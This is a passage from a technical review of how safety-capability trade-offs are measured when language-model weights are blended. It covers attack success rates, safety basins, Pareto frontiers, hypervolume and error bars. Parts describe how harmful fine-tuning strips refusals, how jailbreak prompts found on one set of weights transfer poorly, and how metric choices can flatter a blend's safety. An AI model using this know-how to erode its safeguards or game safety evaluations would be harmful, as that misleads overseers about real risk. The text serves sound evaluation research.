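| 0 | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.2 | 43.9 | 0.125 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 43.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.219 | 40.7 | 38.8 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 0.6 | 43.8 | 0.311 | 48.2 | 46.8 | 45.9 | 58.7 |
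| 0.8 | 42.1 | 0.395 | 67.1 | 52.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At λ = 0.4, the blend's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was 1.9 points higher than the pre-trained model's and 4.4 points higher than the instruction-tuned model's. Its calibration error was less than half that of the instruction-tuned model. The peak gain was marginal for the smallest Gemma models and above four points for the two largest.

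The same blend follows 40.7% of IFEval's instructions, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned parent, and loses 17 points on MATH. It may still be an improvement for uses that don't require following instructions. For this model, λ = 0.9 is a more convincing choice. It gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro, lowers the calibration error by about a fifth, and loses less than one point each on IFEval and MATH.

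That recommendation doesn't carry over to other model families. Here is what a 10% share of the pre-trained model did to seven instruction-tuned models:

| Model | IFEval, λ = 1 → 0.9 | MATH, λ = 1 → 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.6 → 77.6 | 63.1 → 63.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.1 → 76.2 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.4 → 60.8 | 38.1 → 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 → 56.8 | 49.0 → 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.0 → 48.2 | 37.5 → 25.3 |
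| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.2 → 26.6 | 21.8 → 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 → 39.2 | 19.9 → 15.3 |

Llama loses nearly half of its instruction following in that one step, while its MMLU-Pro score stays at 37.7%. Abrupt drops can therefore happen outside safety too. Skills that come mostly from the last stage of training can drop sharply near the end of the path even when knowledge from pre-training is unaffected.

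Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test about hateful statements, drop sharply at the instruction-tuned end. Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, Gemma falls from 86.4 to 58.2, which is 65% of the gap between the instruction-tuned and pre-trained models' scores. Qwen2.5-7B falls from 82.8 to 58.1 in the same step, which already puts it below its pre-trained model's score of 60.3.

It is unclear whether the cliff reflects a change in what the models would write. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but Gemma scores 43.2 both for the pre-trained model and for the blends at λ = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A rate of toxic writing would be unlikely to stay constant to a tenth of a point while the weights changed. They ran their evaluations with a public toolkit in whose version of ToxiGen the model answers yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. A model that gives the same answer every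 time gets a fixed score. If they used that version, the cliff means that the blends lost the ability to recognise hateful statements or to answer in the required form. Neither is strong evidence about whether they would refuse a harmful request.

WMDP has a different limitation because it tests a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. Its multiple-choice questions cover subjects that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and its score is the share a model gets right. A model can pick the correct option on pathogen handling and still refuse to help anyone handle a pathogen. The pre-trained and instruction-tuned models have largely the same knowledge, so we should expect WMDP scores to stay flat along the path, and they do, ranging from 56.2 to 58.8 for Gemma. The scores could stay flat even if the model stopped refusing entirely. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP measures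 harmful compliance, so this sweep has no equivalent of the ASR curve in Farn's.

Hu and colleagues call the pre-trained model a "safety floor". They argue that because it is already public, blending it with a safer model adds no new risk. Their table contains small exceptions. All nine Qwen blends score 1.0 to 2.5 points below the pre-trained model on ToxiGen, and the Gemma blends contain slightly more hazardous knowledge than either parent. The argument also omits usability. A pre-trained model is hard to misuse because it follows instructions poorly. A blend that follows them well but no longer refuses harmful requests could be more useful to an attacker than either parent. The researchers do warn that any blend needs thorough safety testing before release.

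### The safety basin

A separate line of work moves away from a single aligned model and records when its safety gives way. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four chat models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna. They added random noise to the weights,

$$f(\alpha)=S(\theta+\alpha\hat d)$$

where d̂ is a random direction and S is the ASR on 80 AdvBench requests. They scaled the noise to each layer, so α = 0.1 means a change one tenth as large as the layer's own weights. In this formula α is a distance from one model, with no second model at the other end.

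For small α, in either direction, the models stayed as safe as before. Peng and colleagues named this flat region a safety basin. Beyond it, the attack success rate (ASR) rose almost vertically. Scores on three MMLU subjects instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually on both sides.

The judge checked responses against a list of refusal phrases, so a model that had broken down in general could look like one that had lost only its safety. Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently where the ASR was high and that the basin also appeared with other judges, so breakdown probably doesn't explain the edge of the basin. It may explain the far ends, since they also found that models broke down completely once the noise exceeded half the size of the weights.

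They also interpolated from the pre-trained Llama-2-7B to its chat version. The ASR was flat near the chat model, so the basin also exists along a line between two real models. This seems to contradict the ToxiGen cliff, which is right next to the instruction-tuned model on the same kind of path. However, the two tests measure different abilities. Llama-2 could still refuse blunt AdvBench requests at a λ where it had already lost a subtler skill, such as judging whether a sentence is hateful. The model families also differ, which can matter a lot, as the Qwen and Llama rows above show.

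Later papers treat the basin as established. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of perturbations, along two random directions and within fixed limits, that keep the ASR below a threshold. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) repeats the finding of a sudden collapse at the edge as background for a training method. It also requires the safe region to be connected to the aligned model. This requirement is useful for sweeps because a path could leave the safe region and re-enter it, and AsFT's definition would include both safe stretches in one basin.

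The papers are less consistent about how to measure a basin. Peng and colleagues proposed a score called VISAGE, the average safety margin over random perturbations:

$$\mathrm{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[S_{\max}-S(\alpha)\right]\quad\text{subject to } S<S_{\max}$$

With ASR as the safety measure, S_max is 100, so the condition excludes perturbed models that are completely unsafe. Suppose one model has an ASR of 0% up to a distance of 0.1, another has 0% up to 0.4, and each has 100% beyond its own limit. Both get a VISAGE of 100, although the second model's basin is four times as wide. Without the condition, they would get 20 and 80. A high VISAGE therefore does not guarantee that a model can move far before its safety fails. Peng and colleagues accordingly describe the score as an average depth and leave width to future work, while *Continual Safety Alignment* presents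 it as a measure of volume.

The sharpness of the edge also varies. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared several ways of protecting or restoring safety and found that its own method gave a broader basin, in which the ASR rose more slowly as noise increased. The system prompt also matters. When Peng and colleagues removed it from an early Mistral model, VISAGE fell from 74.1 to 20.8 with no change to the weights. Sweeps of the same blends with different system prompts could therefore produce differently shaped curves.

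### What makes a curve gradual or abrupt

The direction in which a model's weights move affects refusals more than the distance they move. A model has billions of weights, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that affects refusals, and most random noise added to the weights leaves refusals unchanged. Fine-tuning, by contrast, moves the weights in a direction that training selects. In Peng's experiments, training Llama-2 on ten harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench from 0.2% to 85.2%.

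A small amount of fine-tuning can also restore safety. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights on 100 harmful examples, which raised its ASR from 1.5% to 95.5%. Further training on a single refusal lowered it to 0%. They found that the weight changes that restore safety lie in a few directions, almost opposite to the harmful ones. The width of a basin under random noise is therefore weak evidence of which λ is safe on the line to a fine-tuned model.

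The mix of test requests affects the curve too, and a simple model shows how. For each harmful request, take the model's preference for beginning a refusal over beginning an answer. With greedy decoding the model refuses as long as the preference is positive. Suppose it changes in a straight line from a at λ = 0 to −b at λ = 1, with a and b both positive. The model then starts to comply at

$$\lambda^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

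and the ASR at any λ is the share of requests whose λ* lies below it. Take three requests with preferences of 7, 8 and 9 at λ = 0, all of which fall by 12 along the path. They flip at 0.58, 0.67 and 0.75, so the ASR goes from 0% to 100% over a sixth of the path. With starting preferences of 2, 6 and 10 they flip at 0.17, 0.50 and 0.83, and the curve is gradual. A repetitive set such as AdvBench should tend to give steeper curves than a varied one.

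The formula also suggests why blending works so well after harmless fine-tuning. Such training doesn't target refusals, so it may leave the model only slightly in favour of complying with many requests it used to refuse. A request with a = 8 and b = 1 flips at λ = 0.89, so a small step back towards the aligned model restores the refusal. If the endpoint was deliberately trained to comply, b might be 8, and the same request would flip at 0.5. This fits the results in SkillSafe-Bench, where Ma and colleagues added "uncensored" vectors and found that the ASR rose steadily, by no more than 15 points for each step of 0.2 in λ. The explanation is still a sketch, since real preferences may not change in a straight line. Testing it would require the verdict on every request at every λ.

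Some shapes in these curves come from the evaluation itself. On Hu's path for Qwen2.5-7B, linear averaging gave IFEval scores of 43.3, 27.0, 50.1 and 32.7 at λ = 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, while SLERP gave 40.7, 44.9, 51.4 and 53.4. The two methods should produce nearly the same models, and their MMLU-Pro scores agree to within 0.2 points at all four values of λ. The zigzag appears on one test with one merging method, so it is more likely to come from a fault in how some of the blends were set up for testing than from the path.

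Plots can hide real jumps as well. Farn and colleagues describe their results as smooth Pareto fronts. Their plots have task score on one axis and ASR on the other, with lines joining the blends in order of λ. Because λ is on neither axis, a jump between neighbouring blends looks like a longer line segment, and the line suggests intermediate models that nobody has tested. Plotting each score against λ makes the jump obvious.

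Reused attack prompts can also make the curve change abruptly. Peng and colleagues tested published jailbreak prompts, four of which worked on the original Llama-2, and found that slightly perturbed copies of the model resisted them much better. Attackers often find such prompts by searching against one exact set of weights. If a tester finds jailbreaks on an endpoint and reuses them along the path, the ASR may drop at the first blend for that reason alone. An attacker who repeats the search on the blend avoids this problem, so a fair curve needs a new search at each λ.

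## Turning scores into a frontier, and how the choice of metric flatters it

A sweep produces a list of models with scores. Joining the scores in order of λ gives a curve, which may include models that are not on the Pareto frontier. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) blends two models that invent traffic situations for testing self-driving cars, one trained to favour danger and the other to favour realism. The paper says that varying λ generates "a continuous Pareto front". Varying λ does give a continuous series of models, but whether those models belong on the frontier depends on their scores.

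With two axes, we can easily extract the frontier by sorting the models from safest to least safe and keeping only those that are more capable than every model above them in the list.

The same procedure works for any pair of scores. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* measured eleven versions of Gemma-3-12B, from the pre-trained model (λ = 0) to the instruction-tuned one (λ = 1). Sorting them by expected calibration error (ECE), best first, puts them in order of λ. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises until λ = 0.4 and then falls, so the procedure keeps the first five models and discards the other six, including the instruction-tuned model.

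### What a coin toss between the endpoints achieves

Surviving that procedure is a fairly weak achievement. A harder test needs no new models. Keep both endpoints, and toss a weighted coin for each request that comes in, sending it to model 1 with probability t and to model 0 otherwise. If s₀(x) and s₁(x) are the two models' scores on prompt x, the expected average over n prompts is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \big[(1-t)\,s_0(x)+t\,s_1(x)\big]=(1-t)\,S_0+t\,S_1$$

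where S₀ and S₁ are the models' own averages. The formula holds for the attack success rate (ASR), the over-refusal rate and accuracy, all with the same t. As t goes from 0 to 1, the pair of models therefore moves along the chord, the straight line between the endpoints on the trade-off plot.

Suppose the safe endpoint has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% and a task score of 60, and the tuned endpoint has an ASR of 40% and a task score of 70. Sending each prompt to one of the two endpoints at random, with equal probability, gives an expected ASR of 21% and an expected task score of 65. A blended model with an ASR of 25% and a task score of 64 is on the Pareto frontier of the three models because neither endpoint dominates it, but the random choice has a lower ASR and a higher task score.

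Comparing against random mixing is standard in work on routing, which sends each request to a cheap or an expensive model to save money. In *RouterBench*, Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024) use random mixing as their baseline and consider a router significant only if it does better. A weight blend should also have to beat random mixing between the models it combines.

A chord can connect any two measured models. All four models that Huang and colleagues compared are on the Pareto frontier, including the ordinary model, which has 40.8% accuracy and 16.7% harmful answers. The two safety-trained models have 32.5% accuracy with 0.8% harmful answers and 56.3% accuracy with 30.8% harmful answers. Randomly sending 35% of requests to the more accurate of these two and the rest to the other gives the same 40.8% accuracy as the ordinary model, with only 11.3% harmful answers. The models that no such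 mixture can beat are the corners of the convex hull, the outer boundary of what random mixing can reach, and they are often fewer than the models on the Pareto frontier.

The chord, which is straight on the trade-off plot, is easy to confuse with a straight line in λ. Plotted against λ, Gemma-3-12B's ToxiGen score drops sharply between λ = 1 and λ = 0.9, moving 65% of the way to the pre-trained model's score. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy moves 64% of the way over the same step, so the blend at λ = 0.9 is almost on the chord. The blend scores 58.2 on ToxiGen, while choosing at random between the two endpoint models, with odds set to match the blend's MMLU-Pro accuracy, would score 58.9.

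Random routing is more useful as a baseline than as a deployed system, because it requires keeping two models in memory and is weak against anyone who retries. If the safe model always refuses a certain request and the tuned one always complies, routing between them with equal probability gives a harmful answer 50% of the time on one attempt, and at least one harmful answer 97% of the time over five. The chord doesn't describe a score that counts success over several attempts, because such a score isn't an average over single answers.

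Random routing is also a weak baseline, because it ignores differences between requests. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) considers a router that can't tell requests apart and two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 99%. To reach 98%, the router has to send 88.9% of requests to the better model. A router that could identify the requests the weaker model would get wrong could reach 98% while sending that model far more requests. Likewise, a filter that sends suspicious requests to the safe endpoint could do much better than the chord, so a blend that beats the chord may still not beat the best use of the two models.

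### The exception for calibration error

ECE is not an average over prompts, and it ignores the direction of the error in each confidence group, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. For model k and group m, let g be the signed error: the sum of the stated confidences minus the number of correct answers, divided by the total number of answers n. It is positive where the model is overconfident, and

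$$\mathrm{ECE}_k=\sum_m |g_{k,m}|$$

A coin toss puts both models' answers into the same groups, so their signed errors mix before ECE takes the absolute value. With many answers in each group,

$$\mathrm{ECE}(t)\approx\sum_m\big|(1-t)\,g_{0,m}+t\,g_{1,m}\big|\;\le\;(1-t)\,\mathrm{ECE}_0+t\,\mathrm{ECE}_1$$

The right-hand side is the chord. The two sides are equal if the models err in the same direction in every group. If one model is overconfident in a group where the other is underconfident, their errors partly cancel and the coin toss scores better than the chord.

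Suppose both models always state 65% confidence, but one is right 75% of the time and the other 55%. Each has an ECE of 0.10, so the chord between them is flat at 0.10. Choosing between the models with a fair coin flip for each question gives answers that are right 65% of the time, which matches the stated confidence and makes the ECE zero.

The user is no better off, because the stated confidence is still 10 points off whichever model answers. Errors can also cancel within a single model. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) describes a group of answers that each have a 0.5 chance of being right, where half have a confidence of 0.35 and half 0.65. The ECE is 0, although the average error is 0.15. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) warns that this makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or just more cancellation.

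In a sweep, a blend can therefore have a lower ECE than the chord but a higher ECE than a coin toss between the two models. The toss can beat the chord by at most 2(1−t) times the ECE of model 0, and by at most 2t times that of model 1. The pre-trained Gemma-3-12B has an ECE of 0.024, so on its path the toss can beat the chord by at most 0.048.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* claims to beat the chord on accuracy against ECE. This objection doesn't apply to its best blends, because they are more accurate than both endpoints and a coin toss between the endpoints can't be. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, is a harder test. For each blend, the table gives the share of requests that a coin toss would have to send to the instruction-tuned model to match the blend's IFEval score, and the chord's ECE at that share.

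| λ | IFEval | Share sent to instruction-tuned model | ECE on the chord | ECE of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.6 | 13% | 0.088 | 0.125 |
| 0.4 | 40.7 | 37% | 0.212 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 49% | 0.272 | 0.265 |
| 0.6 | 48.2 | 50% | 0.278 | 0.311 |
| 0.8 | 67.1 | 83% | 0.445 | 0.395 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 98% | 0.525 | 0.430 |

The blends at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 are worse than the chord. The coin toss does at least as well as the chord, so it beats all six. The blend at 0.5 is better than the chord by 0.007, but the coin toss could be up to 0.025 better than the chord at that share, so either could be ahead. Only the blends at 0.8 and 0.9 clearly beat the coin toss.

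All eleven models are on the Pareto frontier for this pair of scores, since IFEval and ECE both rise at every step. But choosing at random between the pre-trained model and the λ = 0.9 blend beats every blend in between. For example, with the odds set to match the IFEval score at λ = 0.8, the random choice has an ECE of at most about 0.365, compared with 0.395 for the blend. The only corners of the convex hull are the two endpoints and λ = 0.9.

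### Hypervolume and its reference point

Comparing two frontiers is harder than comparing two models, because each frontier usually wins somewhere. The most common summary is the hypervolume. Each model on a frontier P, with safety s and capability c, claims the rectangle between its scores and a fixed reference point r, and the hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once:

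$$\mathrm{HV}(P)=\mathrm{area}\Big(\bigcup_{(s,c)\in P}[r_s,s]\times[r_c,c]\Big)$$

With three axes the rectangles become boxes and the area becomes a volume.

Take two invented sweeps, with safety as 100 minus the ASR:

| Curve | Models (safety, capability) |
|---|---|
| A | (99, 50), (97, 56), (93, 60), (80, 61) |
| B | (99, 50), (85, 63), (60, 65) |

From the reference point (60, 50), curve A covers three strips. Between safety 60 and 80, its best capability is 61, which is 11 above the reference, so the strip has an area of 20 × 11 = 220. The other two strips have areas of 13 × 10 = 130 and 4 × 6 = 24, for a total of 374. Curve B covers a single strip with an area of 25 × 13 = 325, so A has the larger area.

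From (0, 0), B wins by 6,175 to 5,984.

The reversal comes entirely from lowering the safety reference. Both curves reach a safety of 99, so lowering the capability reference adds the same area to each. Each point the safety reference drops below 60 adds 65 units of area to B and 61 to A, because those are the capability scores of their most capable models. B therefore gains 4 units on A per point, and A's lead of 49 disappears once the reference falls below 47.75. B's larger area from (0, 0) thus depends on counting a region of very low safety where neither sweep has a model.

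*Dominance Move* (2017) gives an example in which a small shift in the reference point reverses the ranking of two sets. Lower scores are better on both axes, and one set leads in hypervolume by 44 to 40 with the reference point at (11, 9) but trails by 48 to 49 with it at (10, 11). A common rule, which *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows, is to take the worst value on each axis among the non-dominated models and go one tenth of the range beyond it. For the invented sweeps, this rule puts the reference point at (56.1, 48.5), and A wins by 481 to 448. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) suggests going a whole range beyond the worst value for users who prefer extreme solutions. That moves the point to (21, 35), and B wins by 2,080 to 1,973. The same review finds no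 consensus on where to put the reference point when users have no clear preference.

Hypervolume still has an advantage over cruder summaries such as averages. If every model on frontier A is matched or beaten by a model on frontier B, A can't have the larger hypervolume, but it can have the better average. The review describes a case in which B dominates A but has the worse average on both axes, because B also contains some extreme solutions.

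For a safety–capability sweep, a sensible reference point is the lowest safety and capability that the developer would accept in a deployed model. Areas below those limits then add nothing to the score. Publishing the reference point at which the ranking reverses also helps, and calculating it takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Averaging safety into one score

A weighted average sets an exchange rate between safety and everything else. Jeong and colleagues' SLIM looks for the mixture with the highest average over five domains, so one more percentage point of harmful requests refused is worth as much as one more point in mathematics. Jeong and colleagues also recalculated the best mixture with less weight on safety, leaving the other four domains at 1. The shares of the safety-tuned model in the predicted best mixture were:

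| Weight on safety | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the weight reduces safety's share of the average from 20% to 11%. For Llama, SLIM's formula predicts that this change would remove the safety-tuned model from the mixture, though nobody tested the new mixtures. Neither weight is obviously wrong, but they would lead to very different models.

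An average can also combine a large gain and a large loss into a small difference. On benchmarks not used in the search, SLIM's Llama mixture averaged 4.5 points higher than the mixtures from a rival search method. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts was 27 points higher, but its translation score was 18 points lower.

Li and colleagues point out that an equal-weight average implies that the user has no preference between tasks. They compared merging methods using 20 random sets of weights. A study that needs a single number can also report the range of weights over which its chosen blend stays best. Setting a minimum for safety and then maximising capability is simpler and makes the acceptable level of harm explicit.

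The ASR is an average over kinds of harm. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 99% of requests correctly and gets the other 1% wrong because they all concern one type of drug interaction. On HEx-PHI, a blend that grants every malware request and refuses everything else has an ASR of 9.1%, because malware is one of eleven equal categories. Reporting all eleven rates would show this and requires no extra evaluation. Elbakoury and colleagues recommend a separate minimum for each group that matters, but point out that failures can still concentrate within a group.

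### Narrow axes and relative changes

Plotting software fits each axis to the data, so any range of scores fills the plot. In the sweep of Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, all eleven models score between 28.1% and 29.4% on MMLU-Pro. On an axis cut to that range, the blends from λ = 0.3 to 0.9 form a tall arc above both endpoints. Their IFEval scores range from 22.0 to 41.2, so on axes with equal units the arc would be almost flat.

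A safety axis has the same problem when the test is too easy. The linear medical blend of Farn and colleagues has an ASR of 0.3% on AdvBench and 4.1% on HEx-PHI. If most of a path is near zero on AdvBench, the most capable of those blends looks like it gains capability with no loss of safety. A test is only useful for a frontier if the endpoints' scores differ by much more than the scores from repeated runs of the same model. If they don't, a harder test is needed. Axes can run from the chance level to a fixed upper limit, with the same limits for every model in the study.

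Reporting relative changes gives even more room to choose a flattering number. Suppose the aligned endpoint has an ASR of 2%, the tuned endpoint 40% and a blend 12%. The blend gives 70% fewer harmful answers than the tuned model and recovers 74% of the safety lost in tuning, but it also gives six times as many harmful answers as the aligned model. All three figures are correct, but a paper about blending is more likely to report one of the first two because they make the blend look better.

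"Retains 95% of the original score" can be just as misleading. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if a model is right 99% of the time, retaining 95% of that score means 94.05% accuracy, so the error rate rises from 1% to 5.95%. Similarly, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests could fail almost six times as often and still retain 95% of its score. Using percentages of a score also assumes that zero means no ability. Guessing earns 25 on MMLU, so a fall from 66.0 to 59.4 retains 90% of the score but loses 16% of the part above chance.

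The share of lost safety that a blend recovers is meaningless when fine-tuning did little damage. When Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on code, its rate of harmful answers fell slightly, so there was no loss to recover. Reporting the rates for both endpoints and the blend, with differences in percentage points, avoids all of these problems and lets readers calculate whatever ratio they prefer.

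### Leaving out over-refusal

On Llama, SLIM's mixture refused 75.6% of the harmful WildGuardTest prompts and 16.3% of the harmless ones, both the highest rates among the eleven search methods that Jeong and colleagues compared. It refused 21.5% of the harmless prompts written in the style of an attack.

SLIM ranked first by average score over the five domains when safety was measured only by refusals of harmful prompts. When the safety score also counted refusals of harmless prompts, SLIM fell to second, behind an evolutionary search with 200 evaluations that had been third. The evolutionary search's blends refused far fewer harmful prompts, 52.6%, but only 3.3% of the harmless ones. On Gemma, SLIM was fourth either way, so leaving out harmless prompts doesn't always change a method's rank. The only way to find out is to run them, and running them only on the chosen blend can't show whether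 a neighbouring λ would have avoided most of the needless refusals.

### Smooth lines through few points

Drawing lines between measured models can change which sweep scores higher. From the reference point (60, 50), curve A has a hypervolume of 374 and curve B has 325. If straight lines join the points and the area under them also counts, A gains 20.5 to reach 394.5, while B gains 116 to reach 441. B gains more because it has fewer points and larger gaps between them, so more of its score comes from parts of the curve that weren't measured.

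A straight line between two neighbouring models is legitimate for scores that average over prompts, because choosing between the models at random can reach every point on it. *RouterBench* accordingly compares routers by the area under the convex hull. But a study that offers single blended models can't count those points without building the blends. Its frontier is a staircase, flat from each model to the next and then stepping up or down, and the rectangles of the hypervolume already follow it. A smooth curve that bows outward between the points is unjustified, since it shows a better trade-off than the measured models or any random choice between them.

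When many models are blended, even a large number of tests leaves wide gaps between the tested blends. Li and colleagues ran a direct search over 1,000 combinations of coefficients for eight tasks, which is equivalent to a grid with only 2.4 values per coefficient. Plotting every tested blend, labeled with its λ, shows how much of a frontier was measured.

### Adding axes until nothing loses

Adding an axis can move a dominated model onto the frontier but, apart from exact ties, can never push one off. Five of the eleven Gemma-3-12B models were non-dominated on accuracy and ECE, and all eleven are when IFEval is added as a third axis.

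The effect doesn't require the new axis to measure anything. Give n models random, unrelated scores on d axes. The expected number on the frontier is

$$E_d(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E_{d-1}(k)}{k},\qquad E_1(n)=1$$

To see why, we can rank the models on one axis. The model in place k can be dominated only by the k − 1 models above it, so its chance of being non-dominated is that of a random member of a group of k models compared on the other d − 1 axes. For eleven models, the formula gives an average of 3.0 non-dominated models on two axes, 5.3 on three, 7.3 on four and 8.8 on five. If eleven blends are scored on five benchmarks, most of them could be Pareto-optimal even if the scores were noise. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* advises against counting non-dominated solutions because, with many objectives, often every solution is non-dominated.

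A model that scores best on one axis is always on the frontier, whatever its other scores. The λ = 0.7 blend of Qwen2.5-7B has the highest MMLU-Pro accuracy of the eleven models on its path, at 45.8%, compared with 43.1% for the instruction-tuned model. It is worse than either endpoint on ToxiGen and WMDP, the two safety tests in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, but it is still Pareto-optimal on any set of axes that includes MMLU-Pro.

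Researchers can limit this by choosing the axes before the sweep and reporting how many of the tested models are non-dominated. If ten of eleven are, being on the frontier means little. They can also remove one axis at a time and check whether the blend stays on the frontier. If the axes for the Qwen blend are MMLU-Pro, ToxiGen, WMDP, IFEval and MATH, removing MMLU-Pro leaves the blend dominated by the instruction-tuned model, which scores 71.4 against 55.8 on IFEval and 49.0 against 32.3 on MATH. The blend's place on the frontier therefore depends on an accuracy gain of 2.7 points on one benchmark.

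## Choosing one coefficient and testing the choice

A frontier can contain many models, but a developer usually deploys one. Different selection rules can pick very different models from the same scores. Take an invented sweep from an aligned model (λ = 0) to a task-tuned one (λ = 1):

| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR), % | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 22 | 40 |
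| Task score | 60 | 64 | 67 | 69.5 | 71 | 70 |

Four common rules choose four different blends:

| Rule | λ | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best task score | 0.8 | 22 | 71 |
| Best equal-weight average of task score and 100 − ASR | 0.4 | 4 | 67 |
| Safest model within 2 points of the tuned model's task score | 0.6 | 9 | 69.5 |
| Most capable model with an ASR of 3% or less | 0.2 | 3 | 64 |

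Choosing the coefficient by task score, as Farn and colleagues did, requires no safety tests during the search. But where the task score barely changes with the coefficient, the safety of the chosen model is left to chance. If the coefficient is chosen by a weighted average of task score and safety, the choice depends on the weights, and giving safety a quarter of the task score's weight moves it from 0.4 to 0.6. A capability limit always leaves at least one eligible model, because the tuned endpoint meets the limit, but every eligible model could be dangerous.

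If a safety limit rules out every useful blend, the developer learns that blending isn't enough. This makes a safety limit the most sensible of the four for deployment, ideally with a second limit on over-refusal.

### The largest λ that costs little accuracy

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* interpolates between an original model (λ = 0) and its adversarially trained copy (λ = 1). It chooses the largest λ up to 0.5 that keeps accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, within 0.05 of the original model's. This rule limits capability loss but doesn't use a safety score, so it relies on the assumption that a larger λ makes the model safer.

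Each pair of figures compares the original model with the chosen blend.

| Model | λ | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | ASR on HEx-PHI, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2 | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 20.2 → 20.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.5 | 0.72 → 0.68 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 19.7 → 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.3 | 0.78 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.62 | 43.7 → 9.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.87 | 62.8 → 15.7 |
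| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.68 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.50 | 62.0 → 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.79 | 37.1 → 33.4 |

The CommonsenseQA scores are weak evidence that the blends kept their abilities, because the rule would have rejected any blend that lost more. GSM8K is a better check because it was not used to choose the coefficient. No model lost more than 0.05 on it.

The rule can give up capability for a very small gain in safety. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.05 on both capability tests, while its ASR on HEx-PHI fell by only 0.1 points. An allowance of 0.05 is also large for a weak model. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so guessing scores 0.20. A fall from 0.36 to 0.31 therefore removes almost a third of the accuracy above chance.

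The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is odd because the model's accuracy was unchanged at λ = 0.1, yet every larger value tested failed the rule. If the researchers applied the rule as described, accuracy must drop sharply somewhere above 0.1, and they might have found a safer blend before the drop by testing a finer grid.

### How far one score can be trusted

All of these rules treat measured scores as if they were exact. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, instead treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. For a measured rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error and the 95% margin are

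$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad \text{margin}=1.96\times\mathrm{SE}$$

An ASR of 10% measured on 50 prompts has a margin of error of 8.3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 18%. With 520 prompts, the margin is 2.6 points.

The formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers, because it produces a margin of zero. A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still give this result 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the chance of no harmful answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts is (1 − p)^520, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. A perfect score on AdvBench is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as one harmful answer in 174 requests. For a perfect score on 50 prompts, the limit is 5.8%.

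In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow for small tests. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100% and doesn't shrink to zero width when the observed score is 0 or 100%. If 5 of 50 answers are harmful, the Wilson interval runs from 4.3% to 21.4%.

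Repetitive prompts increase the uncertainty. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions, the standard error on one reading test tripled. AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so its 520 prompts carry less information than 520 independent ones. If they carried only as much as 100 independent prompts, a perfect score would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

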